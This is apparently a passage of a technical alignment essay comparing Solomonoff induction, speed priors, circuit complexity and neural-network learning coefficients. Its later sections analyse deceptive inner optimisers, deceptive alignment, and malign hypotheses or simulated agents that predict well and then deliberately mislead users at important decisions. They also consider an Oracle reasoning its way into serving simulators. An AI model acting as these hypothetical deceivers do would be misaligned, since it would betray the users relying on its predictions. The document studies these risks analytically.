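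Choosing a UTM is therefore similar to choosing an architecture, but a bad architecture can do more harm. The invariance theorem limits the penalty for a bad UTM to a constant, while the penalty for a bad architecture can grow with log n. A network of fixed size may also be unable to represent the true function.

During the debate with Skalse, one of the theory's defenders proposed, as a "wild conjecture", that some monotonic function relates the learning coefficients of two model classes, which would be a loose counterpart of the invariance theorem. If the function has to preserve order, the conjecture cannot hold for all models, because swapping f₁ and f₂ in the model of Lau and colleagues gives the identity a λ of 1/16 and the table 1/2, which reverses their order. Any such result would have to be specific to neural networks.

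People can test an architecture by sampling random networks and seeing what they compute, whereas nobody can run M. Researchers have also kept the architectures that worked on real data and dropped many others. Muhlstein treats this selection as part of the learning process, since researchers' beliefs from earlier experiments enter the design. If so, networks suit natural data partly because of how people chose them, which neither λ nor K describes.

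### Language models as Solomonoff inductors

The description of language models as approximations to Solomonoff induction, which some researchers use, has little content on its own. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as such an approximation for some choice of universal Turing machine and limits on its running time. A machine that runs only that predictor within those limits is enough.

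In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) dispute, among other claims, Wan and Mei's claim that ordinary training approximates Solomonoff's prior. The training loss rewards a model for matching the next-token probabilities in its data but does not weight programs by length. More computation improves the match but does not add this weighting. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may still learn program-like procedures.

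This argument shows that the loss alone is not enough to make a model resemble M, so any resemblance has to come from the data, the architecture or the optimiser. Training with this loss might still produce something like M. If the training data were the output of random programs, the predictor with the lowest expected loss would be the mixture over those programs, and Grau-Moya and colleagues relied on this when they trained their network.

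In the revised version of their January 2026 preprint, Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to predict the next digit in streams from a fixed class of 177,591 programs. They were compared with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple predictor that only counts how often each symbol has appeared. Any mixture that gives this predictor a weight of 0.10 loses at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits more than the predictor does.

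None of the models stayed within that limit. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the simple predictor, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the deficits of the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while those of others kept growing. The models also assigned probability to continuations that no program in the class produces.

The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight of 0.10, which Solomonoff's theory doesn't prescribe. On a UTM where the simple predictor has a 37-bit program, M could be up to 37 bits behind it, about as far as the median model was after 24 symbols. The growing losses are stronger evidence, because a mixture that includes the simple predictor can fall behind it by at most a fixed amount. But 256 symbols are too few to show that the losses would never level off. The models' parameters were also fixed during the test, so it measured how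 they predict in context. A comparison between λ and K is about which functions training prefers, which the test did not measure.

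## Speed priors, circuit size and the cost of computation

K ignores running time, so a 100-bit program that needs a trillion steps is exactly as simple as one of the same length that needs two hundred. A neural network has to produce its output within a fixed number of layers, or within as many passes through them as its users will wait for. Two functions with the same K can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for a network to compute, and λ captures only part of that difference.

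### Trading length against time

Leonid Levin proposed a complexity measure that counts both length and time. The Levin complexity of a string, written Kt, is the smallest value of

length of p + log₂(running time of p)

among all programs p that print the string.

Suppose two programs print the same string. One has 100 bits and runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. The other has 130 bits and runs for 2⁵ steps. K favours the 100-bit program by 30 bits. Under Kt the 100-bit program scores 140 and the 130-bit program scores 135, so the preference reverses. (A machine that reads its program one bit at a time needs at least 130 steps for the longer program. That raises its score to about 137 and leaves the order unchanged.)

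The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search for a program. Levin's search runs in phases. Phase k runs every program of up to k bits and gives a program of ℓ bits 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so a program finishes by phase k exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most k. The search therefore finishes the 130-bit program in phase 135 and the 100-bit program in phase 140. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so the 100-bit program takes about 32 times as long to find.

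*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) contrasts Kt, which adds a penalty that grows with running time, with Kᵗ, which fixes a time limit t in advance and then counts only length. Under Kᵗ, the 100-bit program doesn't qualify with a limit of a million steps, but wins by 30 bits with a limit of two trillion. Bushnaq's induction over limited programs uses a cap, as Kᵗ does.

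### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Some strings have short programs that run for longer than any computable limit would allow. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a sensible prior should give such strings very little weight. Under his speed prior, all the strings that take more than t steps to compute share a total probability of about 1/t. He described a procedure that samples from it:

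1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that took i tosses, the time budget is 2ⁱ steps.
2. Run a universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the budget runs out.

Each bit of a program lowers its probability twice, because the coin has to land the right way and the time budget then halves. A program with ℓ bits and running time t therefore gets a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) derives this form and proposes a variant with weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, which matches Kt directly.

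| Measure | 100 bits, 2⁴⁰ steps | 130 bits, 2⁵ steps |
|---|---|---|
| K | 100 | 130 |
| Kᵗ with a limit of a million steps | does not qualify | 130 |
| Kt | 140 | 135 |
| Kt-based prior, bits of penalty | 140 | 135 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior, bits of penalty | 240 | 265 |

Despite its name, Schmidhuber's speed prior favours the slow program here by about 33 million to one, because each extra bit of length divides a program's prior weight by four, while each doubling of the running time only halves it.

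Both priors shift weight from slow programs to faster ones as the data grow. Suppose a 100-bit program and a 130-bit program print the same endless sequence, taking n² and n steps respectively to print the first n symbols. The 130-bit program has the larger weight after 2³⁰ symbols (about a billion) under the Kt-based prior, and after 2⁶⁰ symbols under Schmidhuber's prior. Under Solomonoff's M, the 100-bit program has about a billion times more weight than the 130-bit program, however long the sequence gets.

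### What speed priors can predict

Filan and colleagues proved the first general bound on how well a speed prior predicts, for the Kt-based prior. The bound covers every source whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. The proof follows the dominance argument for Solomonoff's prior M, except that each program's weight is divided by its running time. If the running time is polynomial in the sequence length n, the extra log loss grows only like log n.

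For a 100-bit program that prints the first n symbols of a deterministic sequence in n² steps, the speed prior's total loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. This bound is about 140 bits after a million symbols and 180 after a trillion, while Solomonoff's prior M loses at most 100 bits. The 2 log₂ n term resembles λ log n, but its coefficient is the exponent of the running time and is unrelated to adjustable parameters.

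Filan and colleagues also bound ordinary prediction errors. If D is the expected extra log loss in nats and L is the expected number of errors made by a forecaster who knows the source, a forecaster using the prior makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more errors. With D = 100 and L = 10,000, that is 2,200 extra errors. If the source is deterministic, L is 0 and the bound falls to 200. The constants depend on the source.

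Schmidhuber's original prior is harder to defend on noisy data. Because it penalizes length twice, the same proof gives a bound with one extra bit of loss for every random bit in the data, which makes the bound useless on a million coin flips. Filan and colleagues prove that the prior makes only logarithmically many errors on deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, and they suspect that no such result holds for noisy ones.

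Unlike M, speed priors are computable, but computing them takes too long to be practical. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the string, and approximating the Kt-based prior takes doubly exponential time with the known method. The difference comes from long programs that run quickly. After 20 phases of the search, the missing contributions total at most a millionth for Schmidhuber's prior but could total nearly a tenth for the Kt-based prior.

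Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation, because Putnam's diagonal argument also works with a time limit. The argument would use such an approximation to build a sequence that the approximation predicts badly. That sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the prior would have to predict it well.

Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that, for fixed limits on running time and program length, a polynomial-time predictor can learn every source within those limits. It can fail on sources just outside them. Nobody can run the Kt-based prior, but it has no such limits.

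### What a feedforward network charges for

A feedforward network sends its input through a fixed sequence of layers, so every function it can represent takes equally long to compute. A 30-layer network uses all 30 layers even to compute a constant. No setting of the weights can compute a function that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform. Depth is therefore a hard limit on computation time, like the limit in Kᵗ. Nothing in the network corresponds to the penalty in Kt, which grows with running time.

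Complexity theorists study the same situation with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates that compute simple operations such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. In a threshold circuit, each gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Goldberg and colleagues describe these circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

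A function with a small circuit always has a fairly short program, because the program can contain a list of the gates. In a circuit of 1,000 gates, specifying each gate's type and two inputs takes about 22 bits, so the whole list takes about 22,000 bits.

A function with low Kolmogorov complexity (K) can still require a large circuit. There are 2^1,048,576 functions that take 20 bits and return one bit, far more than there are circuits with up to 10,000 gates. A program can go through all those circuits and find the first function, in some fixed order, that none of them computes. This program is short, so the function has low K, but it has no circuit of 10,000 gates or fewer. The program would take an extremely long time to run, but K measures only its length.

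The two measures also differ when a computation is repeated. A program stores a subroutine once and calls it ten times, at a few bits per call. A circuit needs ten copies of the gates, and a feedforward network needs ten copies of the weights if the ten uses follow one another in different layers. If a copy takes 200 weights and each weight adds ½ to λ, the penalty at a million data points is about 1,380 nats for one copy and about 13,800 for ten. In this respect the network's penalty is closer to circuit size than to program length.

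A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so using a subroutine at ten positions in one layer takes no more weights than using it once. But each layer has its own weights, so using the subroutine in ten successive layers takes ten times as many.

### Loops and long reasoning

A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, so it needs only one set of weights for a loop, however often the loop runs, just as a program needs to contain the loop's code only once. Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering get the same benefit, because they run the whole network again for each new token.

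*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a model to work through a problem in steps. With ordinary chain of thought, the model writes all its steps into one growing text. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there with the same weights and passes only the answer back. The paper proves that a transformer using chain of thought can imitate a recursive one with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights. The bounds on generalisation for the two approaches therefore differ by at most a constant factor on the training distribution.

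Running time also now varies with the input. A model may write 50 tokens for an easy question and 50,000 for a hard one. If developers cut the model off at a fixed length, running time is still subject only to a cap. If they subtract from its training reward for each token, they add a graded penalty like a speed prior's, except that it grows in proportion to running time rather than to its logarithm.

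λ contains neither price, because it depends only on how the loss varies with the weights. Take a recurrent network that adds wx to its output at each of T steps, so that it predicts Twx, and let the true output be noise that doesn't depend on x. The excess loss is proportional to T²w², and λ is ½ for every T.

The number of steps, T, does affect the constant term. The range of w that keeps the loss below a given tolerance is T times narrower than for a single step, so specifying w takes log₂ T more bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand steps. If 100 weights behaved like this independently, a thousand steps would add 1,000 bits, whereas Kt would add only 10 for the whole program. The extra bits arise because errors accumulate over the steps. A loop that corrects its own errors, like the majority vote in the noisy Turing machine example, could avoid much of this increase.

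In a feedforward network, λ is closer to a count of the parts in use. If a subnetwork with 1,000 weights computes the function, λ is at most about 500, plus ½ for each connection that has to stay at zero to keep the idle neurons from interfering. Degeneracy within the subnetwork can lower λ further, so it can be well below an estimate based on gate count.

### Weight norms and gate counts

The sharpest results connecting networks with circuits concern weight size. Musat reports that Arthur Jacot proved one in 2025 for ResNets, networks in which each layer adds its output to its input. Jacot's result is that, for any real-valued function, the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates it gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest weight norm of a ResNet that approximates it, and vice versa. The bounds leave some slack, so a slightly smaller norm doesn't guarantee a smaller circuit.

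In Musat's own theorem, the smallest norm of a transformer that runs in a loop tracks program length divided by the logarithm of that length. The contrast fits the subroutine example, because a small norm means few gates when weights act once but a short program when the network can reuse them. The comparison is loose, since the two theorems use different networks and different kinds of weights.

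Musat also summarises other recent work on more restricted networks. Mingard and colleagues relate the complexity of two-layer networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 to the size of the smallest formula that is an OR of ANDs. Ahvonen and colleagues match networks that use floating-point numbers with Boolean programs. These results are stated in terms of the size of networks or of their weights, not in terms of λ. The proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about narrow and wide networks comes closer to λ because it is about volume.

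Circuit size is computable, unlike K, because one can try every circuit up to a given size, but it is hard to compute quickly. Goldberg and colleagues explain that a fast, exact test for whether a short program can produce a given string within a time limit would break all one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on these functions. Sampling gives only a rough estimate of the learning coefficient λ, but it works on networks with billions of weights.

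### Can the smallest circuit contain an inner optimiser?

Alignment researchers became interested in how much computation algorithms use because they worried about learned models with goals of their own. In the informal post *Open question*, Paul Christiano imagines searching for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and using it to make future predictions. The search might return an inner optimiser, which he calls a "daemon", that predicts well only because it has realised that good predictors survive. Under other conditions, it might choose its predictions to serve its own goals.

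Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has this problem and blamed it on "too much compute". He suspected that the fastest way to solve any particular problem would not involve an optimiser of this kind. To make the suspicion precise, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be such an optimiser.

He gave two reasons to expect that the answer is no. First, an optimiser that pursues its own goals has to work out whether it should predict well. If it always concludes that it should, a circuit that goes straight to predicting gives the same outputs with fewer gates. For example, if 50,000 of a circuit's million gates do this deliberating, replacing them with a fixed "yes" leaves 950,000, so the original was not minimal. Second, some part of the optimiser must solve the problem, so the optimiser contains a smaller circuit that does only that.

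This is hard to turn into a proof. The deliberation and the useful work may be entangled, and in the extreme case somebody could scramble the circuit cryptographically so that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller one. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without showing how to find it. Christiano also had no exact definition of an optimiser.

Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection, based on human evolution. Evolution selects for reproduction, but people want tasty food and friends, because working out each time what helps reproduction would take too much computation. A minimal circuit might likewise save computation by pursuing useful subgoals directly, and it would keep pursuing them in environments where they were no longer useful.

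Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of optimiser. An "upstream" optimiser has a goal that leads to good performance in training, as a desire for food leads to reproduction. A "downstream" optimiser has some other goal and performs well in training as a means to it. The argument about wasted gates works at most against downstream optimisers, the kind involved in deceptive alignment. He considered upstream ones more likely but easier to handle, since testing a wider range of situations can expose them.

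Some problems also contain an agent from the start. A commenter considered the smallest circuit that can simulate any given Turing machine for a fixed number of steps. If the input describes a machine that simulates a human mind, the circuit runs that mind. Christiano wanted to exclude such cases by requiring a "generic" problem, but did not define the term exactly.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, then constructed a counterexample that many readers accepted. According to later comments, its main idea is that a minimal circuit may do some learning internally. If a problem consists of a great many small prediction tasks, each with its own examples, storing a solution for every task would take too many gates, so the smallest circuit contains a general learning procedure and runs it on the examples. The model this procedure selects need not be minimal, and it can be a deceptive optimiser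 that does well on the small task and fails later.

The argument about wasted gates doesn't apply to this model. The model deliberates using gates that the learning procedure needs for every task, so deleting them would break the solutions to other tasks. The outer circuit is as small as possible, but it still produces a deceiver.

In a later comment under *Open question*, a reader asks whether this counts against minimal circuits or only against the learning procedure inside them. Developers could try to make the inner search use the same safeguard as the outer one. If the people who judge the model's forecasts understand why a search with a penalty on computation is safer, they will trust forecasts from such a search more, and training will push the model towards using one. The commenter thinks it "totally unclear" whether this can work at every level, but plausible enough to keep studying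 penalties on computation.

### Speed as a counterweight to deception

The case for a speed penalty holds even if circuits are not perfectly minimal. A deceptive model has to do the task and also keep track of its goals, judge whether it is in training and decide to cooperate, which takes more computation than simply doing the task. If training favours less computation, it should favour the model that does not deceive.

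How much this helps depends on the size of the penalty. Kt adds a penalty of 0.07 bits if deliberation makes a model's running time 5% longer, and one bit if the running time doubles. If the deceptive model had a description 50 bits shorter, it would need 2⁵⁰ times as much computation to lose that advantage. Speed priors like Levin's or Schmidhuber's are therefore very weak protection. A prior that halves a circuit's weight for each extra gate would add a penalty of 50,000 bits for 50,000 gates of deliberation, enough to outweigh almost any saving in description length.

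A penalty that steep can damage generalisation. On a Turing machine, an extreme preference for speed favours a lookup table of the training answers, which would be right on a new input only by chance. A penalty on circuit size discourages large tables, because storing many unrelated answers takes many gates. A penalty on depth barely discourages them, since a circuit can look up one entry among N in about log₂ N layers. For a million entries that is about 20 layers, fewer than a large network has.

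Even moderate speed penalties could favour shortcuts. Yang and colleagues describe models that learn to copy a value visible in their earlier steps because it always equals the final answer in training. This rule fails on problems outside the training domain. They attribute the copying to a preference for simple rules, but copying also takes less computation than working out the answer, so a speed penalty would favour it too.

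A penalty on time also may not eliminate the simplicity prior. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses the hope that a sharp speed prior could leave a model no time for deceptive reasoning, along with a rebuttal close to Hubinger's idea. If the tasks are varied enough, the best use of limited time is to run a fast learning algorithm inside the model. That algorithm has to choose among hypotheses that fit its examples, and if it prefers simple ones, the model still has a simplicity prior.

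The same post considers reporters, models that developers train to answer questions about what another model knows. A reporter could read the answer from the other model's internal variables, or it could work out what a human observer would believe and report that belief. Reading the answer should take less computation, so a speed prior seems to favour the honest reporter. The rebuttal is that this depends on what the prior penalises, such as circuit depth, and on how it weighs computation against the length of the reporter's description.

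Depth also matters for deception in an ordinary feedforward network. Deliberation can run in parallel with the task, in neurons that would otherwise be idle, so a penalty on weights counts against it but a penalty on time does not. Limiting depth therefore helps prevent deception only if the deliberation needs more sequential steps than the network has layers. If a model reasons in text before answering, developers can penalise long deliberation by penalising each token, unless the model can fit the deliberation into the layers it already uses for every token.

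## Whether a neural network posterior can be malign

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that Solomonoff's universal prior is malign, meaning that it gives substantial weight to hypotheses containing agents with goals of their own, who choose their predictions to influence whoever uses them. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expands the argument and collects objections to it. Xu also reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the prior implicit in neural networks, and expects this prior to make the networks generalise catastrophically.

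The original argument relies on programs that can run for any length of time. Whether it also applies to a posterior over network weights depends on which of its premises require unlimited runtime.

### Agents inside short programs

M has no penalty for running time, so a few lines of code count as simple even if they run for longer than the age of our universe. Some such programs simulate whole worlds. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and one of them told Xu that the 6-byte version contains about 4 bytes of information. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that fits in an 8 × 8 square, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads the program's output from one cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total to 16 bytes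 and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

The starting pattern is the least certain item. Xu cites a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but nobody has shown that any pattern in so small a square leads to intelligent life.

Xu expects agents to appear in many simple worlds because evolution is a simple regularity. Agents with preferences tend to gather resources, so they control more of their world over time. They also study its physics. If the laws are simple, the agents can infer that programs simulating their world have noticeable weight in M, and that their actions affect M's predictions.

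Each program needs a rule, which Xu calls an output channel, that turns some part of its world into output. The agents look for channels that take few bits to describe, such as one that reads a cell near the starting pattern, and take control of the parts of the world those channels read. They can then choose the output, which may let them influence people in other universes who use M to make decisions.

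To have any influence, the agents must first predict well, because every wrong prediction reduces their program's weight. They therefore simulate the user's world and output the data the user observes. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they output whatever will lead the user to act in their favour.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well for N steps and then turns malign need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because its code contains only the laws of the simulated world and the output rule. The code doesn't have to specify the switch, since the inhabitants of that world decide to change their behaviour.

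### Why the malign program might be shorter

Suppose the data are what a certain person types. A benign program could simulate our universe and then output that person's keystrokes. The laws of physics may take few bits to specify, but picking out one keyboard in the universe could take many.

The agents choose which data their program outputs, so the program doesn't specify the keyboard. They can ignore every place where nothing important depends on M. For example, suppose the honest program needs 200 bits for physics and 300 bits to locate the data. The agents' program takes 250 bits, and the agents divide their output evenly among 2²⁰⁰ decisions they want to influence. The honest program then gives the data a weight of 2^(−500), and the agents' program gives them 2^(−450). As long as both predict equally well, the agents' program keeps its advantage of 2⁵⁰ to 1, however much data arrives.

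Xu estimates the anthropic update, which is how much the agents gain by being selective. They gain 20 to 30 bits by restricting themselves to users whose universal machine gives the agents' own world a short program, perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion. If one decision in a thousand is important, they gain another 10 bits by concentrating on those decisions.

An honest program could make the same saving if its code defined "an important decision that someone makes with M", but the definition might be long. The agents don't need it in the code because they already know what they care about. Whether the argument works therefore depends on the relative lengths of two programs that nobody can write down, and Xu's figures are guesses.

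### Objections to the original argument

Agents in different worlds want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest world whose agents care about a given decision probably dominates. If agents from a hundred equally simple worlds competed, those in each world could act with a probability of 1% and still gain on average.

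The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). M is uncomputable, so a world that runs on a program cannot contain anyone who uses M exactly. The agents can only simulate people who use a computable substitute. A substitute that is good in practice will favour fast programs, so it will give very little weight to a program that has to simulate the agents' entire universe. The agents therefore can't work out how to use their influence over M, and they have almost no influence over the substitute they can understand.

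Simulating the substitute also leads to a loop. If the substitute runs the program that contains the agents, they have to simulate themselves, and every level of nesting slows the simulation. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the substitute reads their output, that moment is far in their own past.

One reply was that the agents need only a rough understanding. An expert who competes with nine others to advise a government can guess what officials look for without simulating the government. In response, nostalgebraist compared the problem to air flowing over a wing. A theory that leaves out the thin layer of slow air at the surface gets the large-scale behaviour wrong, however thin the layer is. Small approximation errors might likewise change the agents' situation completely.

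A user could also make the choice of universal machine depend on detailed historical records. Agents who couldn't predict the machine would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by choosing their targets, although a civilisation with enough computing power might simulate the history.

Other critics trace the problem to how M treats the predictor. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) notes that Solomonoff induction doesn't treat the predictor as a computer running inside the world it predicts. He thinks this makes the argument somewhat more credible, though he still has many reservations. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, argues that any sufficiently powerful AI is vulnerable if its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such hypotheses have to locate the observer in the world, and malign ones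 need fewer bits to do so.

Kosoy's remedy is to use hypotheses that describe the world without locating an observer. Christiano agreed that this removes one advantage of malign hypotheses but doubted that it solves the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, instead construct Solomonoff-style agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. This places the agent inside the worlds it considers. But each hypothesis still has to produce that particular agent's actions and observations, so it still seems to need extra bits to locate them.

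### The same argument without program lengths

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument for malignity doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. He imagines an extremely capable AI, the Oracle, that honestly predicts what people will observe after each decision they might make. Humans must choose between going to war with neighbouring aliens and giving in to their demands, and they ask the Oracle which choice their president will approve of ten years later. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice.

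The Oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. A short simulation containing only the Oracle and its observations takes little compute, so there could be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. Someone who wanted to influence real Oracles would have reason to run such simulations and reward a particular answer in them. The Oracle estimates what typical simulators want, concludes that they favour the aliens, and predicts that the president will approve of giving in. Because the real Oracle reasons the same way, the simulators influence a real decision.

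In Matolcsi's version the simulators win by running many copies, whereas in the Solomonoff version a single copy may be enough if its location in its universe takes few bits to describe. Matolcsi blames the failure mainly on asking for a probability. A decision matters far more if the world is real, so people should weight each possibility by how much depends on it, which greatly reduces the influence of simulations that take little compute.

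A reader of Wyeth's post objected that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any observation, so nobody can infer from it what the simulators want. Wyeth replied that if only one suitable world exists, Solomonoff induction will in effect identify that world's values, and that if there are several, their values may have something in common. Matolcsi expects none of this to matter in practice in the near future.

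His version applies to neural networks more directly than Christiano's. It concerns the beliefs of a very capable reasoner, so it would apply to a trained network that reasoned in this way, whether or not the network's prior resembled M. But it gives no reason to think that training would favour such a network.

### Can a network hold a simulated world?

The 16 bytes in Xu's estimate are enough for a world of agents only because the program can run for as long as evolution takes. A feedforward network with 100 layers finishes after 100 steps. A language model with 100 layers that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning runs about five million layers in sequence. That is far too few steps for life to evolve in a simulated world and for its inhabitants to build computers and simulate our world. The state of such a world also wouldn't fit in the model's context window.

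A network could instead represent the agents directly, without simulating their history. Its weights would then have to encode what the agents know and how they reason, whereas in Xu's version a short rule generates both through an enormous amount of computation. Any limit on computation, such as the speed priors in the previous section, weakens the argument in this way.

A limit on computation also excludes the honest hypothesis in Xu's version, which simulates our universe from the beginning. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post made this point about Solomonoff induction with a time limit, and another replied that most of science consists of efficient approximations. In a network, the honest hypothesis is an efficient rule that goes from the input to the output. It doesn't have to simulate a universe and find a keyboard in it, so the agents can no longer gain an advantage by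 locating the data more simply.

If the second conjecture in *From SLT to AIT* held for some architecture, it could restore part of the argument, because short programs containing agents would be favoured along with all other short programs. But the conjecture covers only programs that run within limits on time and memory, and a program in which a whole civilisation has to evolve exceeds those limits.

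### Does a low λ favour agents?

Suppose that two regions of parameter space fit the training data equally well, and that the networks in one of them contain an agent with its own goals. In Solomonoff's mixture, a 40-bit advantage for the agent from the anthropic update would stay at 40 bits as the data grows. In the network posterior, a difference of 2 in λ is worth about 40 bits at a million data points and 80 bits at a trillion. With a million, it can cancel or double the agent's advantage, depending on which region has the lower λ.

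Nobody has measured this difference for an agent and an honest predictor, so we can't tell from λ which one the posterior prefers. But λ does affect Xu's point about the switch. If a network has a few neurons that detect an important decision and change the output, and no training input activates them, their weights have no effect on the training loss and add nothing to λ. But because the loss doesn't depend on these weights, the posterior spreads them over all their possible values, and only a small share of those values would produce the malign response.

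If the malign response requires 50 such weights to lie in the right tenth of their range, its share is 10^(−50), the same as for any other specific response that depends on 50 untrained weights. But a network that decides to switch uses knowledge and planning that it also needs for its training tasks. The training data constrain the weights responsible for these abilities, so no separate set of weights has to have the right values by chance. Xu's reply therefore applies to networks, but only for agents whose reasoning also helps them do well in training.

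Long simulations have a further disadvantage in a network, because a weight used in a loop needs more precision when errors accumulate. If a simulated world needed 2⁴⁰ steps and depended on 100 such weights, the extra precision would total 4,000 bits, whereas M has no penalty for the number of steps.

### A decision worth influencing

Xu estimates that someone who uses M for an important decision has already observed at least a megabyte of data, which would show the agents what they need to know to choose their target: that the decision is important and which version of M the person is using. The data for a network that reads handwritten digits contain no such information. A reader of Xu's post made a similar objection about M itself, arguing that the agents have nothing to gain when somebody uses it to test a random number generator on 64-bit strings. Xu replied that agents would target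 decisions that control substantial resources.

General-purpose language models come closer to meeting the condition. Their training text describes AI companies, how they train and test models, and what people use the models for. A sufficiently capable model could learn from this that it is a model and that some of its answers matter more than others.

But the model gets this knowledge from its training data, while the inhabitants of a simulated world would have to get it by simulating our world. They would also have to identify the architecture and the training set, and arrange for their own world to occupy a large region of that architecture's parameter space. A network of fixed depth can't run their world, so its parameter space contains no such region.

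### Can gradient descent find it?

In a Bayesian mixture, every hypothesis has some weight from the start. Gradient descent instead changes a single network step by step, so a solution that training never reaches has no influence, whatever its posterior weight. The parity problem was an example, because the gradient contained almost no information about the right subset.

A simulated world would probably be similar. Simulating a universe whose inhabitants have not yet found our data does not help predict that data, so a network that contained most of the simulation would do no better than one that contained none of it, and gradient descent would have no gradual improvement to follow. The ability to plan or search, however, can develop gradually, since a model that plans a little better does slightly better on any task that requires planning. This difference seems likely, but no experiment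 has compared the two routes.

Christiano also thinks that malign agents are unlikely to matter much for realistic versions of the universal prior. He argues that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis far more intelligent than itself is using its computing power badly, because it could have used that power to be more intelligent. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that a predictor can reason about distant agents and guess what they would do without running them. For a neural network, Kosoy's objection leads back to Matolcsi's Oracle, where the danger lies in the conclusions the model draws.

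### What the loss bounds allow

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to Xu's argument by pointing to M's performance guarantee. With enough data, no computable predictor does better than M in any computable world, so agents who keep distorting their predictions must eventually lose their influence. He argued that training M on enough data before using it would therefore remove the malign agents. He noted that the guarantee doesn't cover worlds whose future depends on the predictions, but he expected the problem to disappear once researchers understand predictors that are part of their own environment.

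Christiano answered that agents need to make only a few wrong predictions. They can wait for an important decision on which the user gets no feedback, or none in time to recover. Suppose that the malign program starts with 2²⁰ times the weight of the honest one and predicts perfectly for a billion steps. On one decision it then gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1,000. The mixture's prediction is nearly the same as the malign program's, so the user is almost certain of the wrong outcome. The malign program loses about 10 bits for the error and still has about a thousand times the honest program's weight.

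A total error of 10 bits fits easily within a K(μ) bound of several hundred bits. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, a participant offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how such bounds could rule out inner optimisers. Another pointed to the bound on total error for Solomonoff induction with a time limit. The first replied that inner optimisers stay well below the bound and can choose when to make their deliberate errors.

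The loss bound for a singular model grows with the data, unlike the bound for M, so it leaves more room for errors. With λ = 50, the leading term λ log n is about 1,000 bits at a million data points and 2,000 at a trillion. If each error adds 10 bits of loss, that would allow 100 errors at a million data points and 200 at a trillion, although an honest learner uses most of this allowance on learning.

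Watanabe's formula for new data has the same weakness. At a million data points and λ = 50, the expected excess loss is 0.00005 nats per point. An error of 10 bits is about 6.9 nats, so a model could make an error that large on every input of a kind that occurs once in 140,000 cases without exceeding that average. Bushnaq's bound extends to inputs outside the training distribution, but it also limits only the total.

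All these bounds measure prediction error in bits. An error that kills someone can have the same loss as one that misspells a name. The bounds also assume that a hypothesis can only output predictions. Another comment on Wyeth's post notes that a real program might try to trick the hardware it runs on.

One possible safeguard is to act only when all hypotheses with noticeable weight agree. In his discussion with Kosoy, Christiano explained that this fails when the honest hypothesis has too little weight to be counted. If the user ignores everything with less than a billionth of the total weight, the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of the malign one. In a network posterior, an honest region whose λ is 2 higher than the malign region's is already outside this margin at a million data points, and more data widens the gap. If the honest region's λ is 2 lower, more data makes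 the malign region's weight negligible instead.

The bound on M that Troiani and Murfet proved doesn't help decide which of these is true. It counts only the contribution of one harmless sampler, which contains no agents. M is a sum over all programs, and a lower bound on the sum doesn't show which programs contribute most. If the harmless sampler contributed 2^(−1000) to the probability M gives the data and a malign program contributed 2^(−900), the theorem would still hold, and the malign program would determine M's predictions almost entirely.

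### Inner optimisers

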